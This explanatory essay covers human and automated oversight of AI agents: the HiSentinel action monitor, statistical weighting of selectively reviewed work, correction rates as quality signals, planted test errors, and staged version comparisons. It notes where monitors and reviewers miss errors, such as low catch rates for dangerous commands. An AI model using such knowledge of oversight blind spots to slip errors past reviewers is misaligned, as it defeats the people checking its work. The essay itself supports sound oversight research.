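*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HiSentinel, a small model that checks each of a coding agent's actions before it runs. It can allow the action, send it back with advice, or pause the agent to ask a person. HiSentinel learned which actions to stop from a larger model that had access to how each training session continued. With HiSentinel's help, the agent Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 tasks instead of 15. The team judged that 109 of HiSentinel's 242 interventions helped, 106 made no difference and 27 did harm. The stronger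 Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 33 tasks instead of 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

One reason to check actions before they run is that an overseer who waits for something to look wrong will often step in too late for the agent to recover. The HiSentinel paper cites an analysis of 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks, half of which contained the decisive mistake by step 7. Recovery typically became impossible around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16.

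Models and people also step in at different times. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models and people monitored a student solving brain teasers. The models intervened more often than people did. They also intervened much earlier, on average about a quarter of the way through, compared with three quarters for people. This is another reason to log whether a person or a program stepped in.

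### What selective review hides

When people review only part of an agent's work, the reviewed part is rarely typical. Suppose an invoice agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and flags 500 of them as doubtful. Reviewers check all 500 and find 100 errors. They also check 190 of the other 9,500, chosen at random, and find four. Each action in this sample stands for 50 actions, so its errors count 50 times:

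| | Actions | Reviewed | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 190 | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 690 | 104 | | 300 |

The estimated error rate is 3%. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i\,\text{reviewed}} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 if action $i$ was wrong and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that somebody would review it. Without weights, the same records give misleading answers. The error rate among reviewed actions is 104 in 690, or 15%. If developers count all unreviewed work as correct, it is 104 in 10,000, or 1%.

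The weighted estimate is very uncertain because two thirds of it comes from four cases. The unflagged actions could plausibly contain from 55 to 500 errors, so the overall rate could be between about 1.5% and 6%. Even if reviewers find no errors in $n$ randomly chosen cases, the true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, by the rule of three. For 190 cases that is 1.6%, or 150 errors among the 9,500.

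*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on errors in AI-produced labels, describes checking only the records the AI flagged as common practice. In one of its examples, the records that the AI had failed to flag caused 91% of the bias in the result. The paper's method gives no verdict in a case where a pilot check of 400 records found only four such misses.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that an ordinary average over selectively reviewed cases can remain wrong even with unlimited reviews. Weighting corrects the average, but only if every action has some chance of review and the software records that chance. If the clerk picks whichever unflagged invoices look interesting, nobody knows each invoice's chance of review, so the right weights can't be calculated.

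Selection also distorts training, because the flagged actions are 5% of the agent's work but 72% of the reviewed examples. An agent trained on these examples without weights would see far too many difficult invoices, and might learn to expect problems where there are none. Weighting the examples restores the proportions but magnifies reviewers' mistakes, since one wrongly judged invoice from the sample counts as 50.

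The same weights can help to decide how much to review. In a method by Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, people check every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, and a random share $\gamma$ of the rest. An error in the random checks raises the threshold sharply, because it probably stands for many others. An error below the threshold lowers it slightly. In this way the method steers the share of errors that nobody reviews towards a chosen target, such as 10%. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the actual share differs from the target by at most

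$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the threshold's steps and $n$ is the expected number of errors, whether or not anyone finds them. If $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.02, the limit is $100/n$. With 3,000 errors that is about three percentage points, but with 300 it is 33, which is useless for a target of 10%. The proof also assumes that reviewers catch every error they see, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

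### Do fewer corrections mean a better agent?

If overseers correct only real errors, the number of corrections is

$$\text{corrections} = \text{errors} \times \text{catch rate}$$

Suppose the clerk made 20 corrections per 1,000 invoices in spring and makes 10 in autumn. The log doesn't show whether the agent is making half as many errors or the clerk is catching half as many. This matters because a better agent needs less supervision, while a less attentive clerk is a reason for more checks.

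The fall may also be due to chance. Even if the true rate hadn't changed, two batches of 1,000 invoices would differ this much about one time in ten. Or the work may have become easier, for example because a supplier with confusing invoices went out of business. Conversely, if the agent improves but the company gives it harder invoices, corrections may stay level and hide the progress.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, removed most of these complications by giving seven coding agents the same tasks and the same kind of simulated user. They rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions, including some from SWE-chat. After each turn by the agent, a language model that knows what the original user wanted decides whether to object, ask, add a requirement or stay silent. An explicit correction counts as 1 and a hint that something may be wrong as 0.2:

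| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Weighted corrections per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

With a simulated user, stronger agents needed fewer corrections (correlation −0.92). The simulated user doesn't get tired or start to trust an agent that has done well, so falling attention can't explain the pattern. Correction rates can therefore measure an agent's quality when attention and tasks stay the same.

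Corrections are a coarse measure even then. GPT-5.5 succeeded more often than GLM-5.1 but needed slightly more corrections, and the correlation weakens to −0.81 without MiniMax-2.7. Two successive versions of one agent may differ as little as the models in the middle of the table.

The simulated user also can't interrupt an agent mid-turn or edit its files. When human judges had to pick the real user from pairs of sessions, they chose the simulated one 46% of the time. The simulated user's behaviour is thus fairly realistic, but it may not notice the same errors as a person.

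### Planting known errors

An employer can tell a better agent from a less attentive clerk by directly measuring how often the clerk catches errors. Software occasionally replaces a correct proposal with one that contains a known error, and records whether the clerk notices. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. Their software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and tells the screener after the decision that the object was artificial.

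If the clerk catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her catch rate is about 80%, and 20 real corrections suggest about 25 real errors. In the autumn, the planted errors distinguish the two explanations:

| | Spring | Autumn, better agent | Autumn, less attentive clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections per 1,000 invoices | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Estimated real errors | 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

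Planting fewer errors would save time but might not show whether the clerk's catch rate had changed. If the clerk caught eight of ten in spring and four of ten in autumn, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

The employer could instead have a second person recheck a random sample of approved invoices, which requires no planted errors. But if one approved invoice in 200 is wrong, the second reviewer has to check about 2,000 to find ten that the clerk missed, whereas testing the clerk with 50 planted errors takes 50 reviews.

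The estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. If they are all obvious, such as an extra zero in the sum, the clerk's catch rate will look too high, and developers will underestimate the number of real errors. Developers can plant copies of the agent's past mistakes, but only those that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how to imitate the kinds that everyone has missed.

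Planted errors also change the clerk's work. With 50 planted errors and 25 real ones, two thirds of the errors she sees are artificial, and she may resent spending time on them. People are also less likely to report a target when targets are rare, so the added errors may keep her more alert. Her measured catch rate would then be higher than her rate without the test.

If the reviewer approves a planted error, software must stop the payment before any money leaves the account. It must also mark the record as a test, so that developers don't train the agent on a false payment or count the error as the agent's own.

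### Comparing the new version with the old

Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing both versions on the same invoices, which they keep out of training. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 1,000 wrong and the new one 20. If the two versions had been tested on different invoices, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in five. When both are tested on the same invoices, developers can ignore those that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the new version fixes 16 of the old errors and makes six new ones, the chance falls to about one in 20.

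The correct answers for such a test should not come only from the clerk's approvals. Suppose the old version made 25 errors and she caught 20. The other five are now in the answer key as correct payments. A new version that pays the right amount in those five cases would be marked wrong, while the old version would be marked right.

Automatic judges can favour one version as well. Ao and colleagues prove that a judge's scores alone can't reliably identify the best version if the judge's bias differs between versions. More scores may only increase confidence in the wrong choice. Their correction combines a score for every case with a human review of some:

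$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[F_i + \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - F_i)\right]$$

Here $F_i$ is the judge's score and $Y_i$ the reviewer's. $A_i$ is 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is again the probability of review. Suppose the judge gives the new version 0.90 and the old one 0.86. If the weighted reviews show that the judge overrates the new version by 0.08 and the old one by 0.01, the corrected scores are 0.82 and 0.85, so the old version scores higher. On a task of sorting support tickets, the method picked the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human review by 90%.

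Tests before release can't include invoices that nobody has seen yet, so developers also need to compare versions in real use. In a staged release, the new version handles perhaps 10% of the work at first. If software assigns invoices to the versions at random and doesn't show the clerk which is which, she should be about equally attentive to both. When she is tired, she misses errors from both versions, so the ratio of corrections still reflects the ratio of errors. Cursor's A/B tests of Composer compared versions in this way. The method fails if the new version's errors are harder to see, because she then catches a smaller share of them, and planted errors of the old kind won't reveal the difference.

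The first stage mainly protects against disasters. If the new version handles 1,000 invoices without a serious error, then by the rule of three, its serious error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 in the next 10,000 invoices. A modest improvement would take far longer to detect.

Some errors are discovered only when a supplier complains. If half of all complaints arrive within ten days and the rest within 30, a version released ten days ago will seem to cause half as many as an equally good version from last month. Developers should therefore count complaints over the same period after each payment, such as 30 days. Ao and colleagues show that late reviews need not make their comparison method less reliable or more expensive, although they delay the decision by at most the longest review delay.

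### What the next correction costs

As an agent improves, each further correction takes more work to obtain. If the clerk spends one minute on each review and catches 80% of the errors she sees, the cost rises like this:

| Agent's error rate | Reviews per correction | Clerk's time per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 25 minutes |
| 1% | 125 | about 2 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | about 21 hours |

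If her catch rate has also fallen to 20% by the last stage, one correction takes 5,000 reviews, or 83 hours.

Flags help reviewers find errors with fewer checks. In the example with 10,000 actions, reviewers found one error for every five flagged actions, but only one for every 48 in the random sample. But corrections from flagged work mostly teach the agent to avoid the kinds of errors that flags already catch. The remaining errors are increasingly ones that flags miss, so developers need to keep some random checks even though these seem inefficient.

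Rare corrections are also harder to learn from. Fifty corrections of the same tax code show a clear pattern, while a single correction may reflect a general fault, an unusual supplier or the clerk's own mistake.

Apart from its value as training data, a review is worthwhile for the company if it saves more than it costs. The expected saving is the probability of an error, times the share of errors caught, times the cost of the error. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% and the clerk catches 80% of errors. Checking a payment on which a mistake would cost 60 euros then saves about five cents on average, which is less than the 50 cents that a one-minute check costs if the clerk's time costs 30 euros an hour. For a payment of 20,000 euros that the company could not recover, the same check saves 16 euros on average, so the clerk should still check it.
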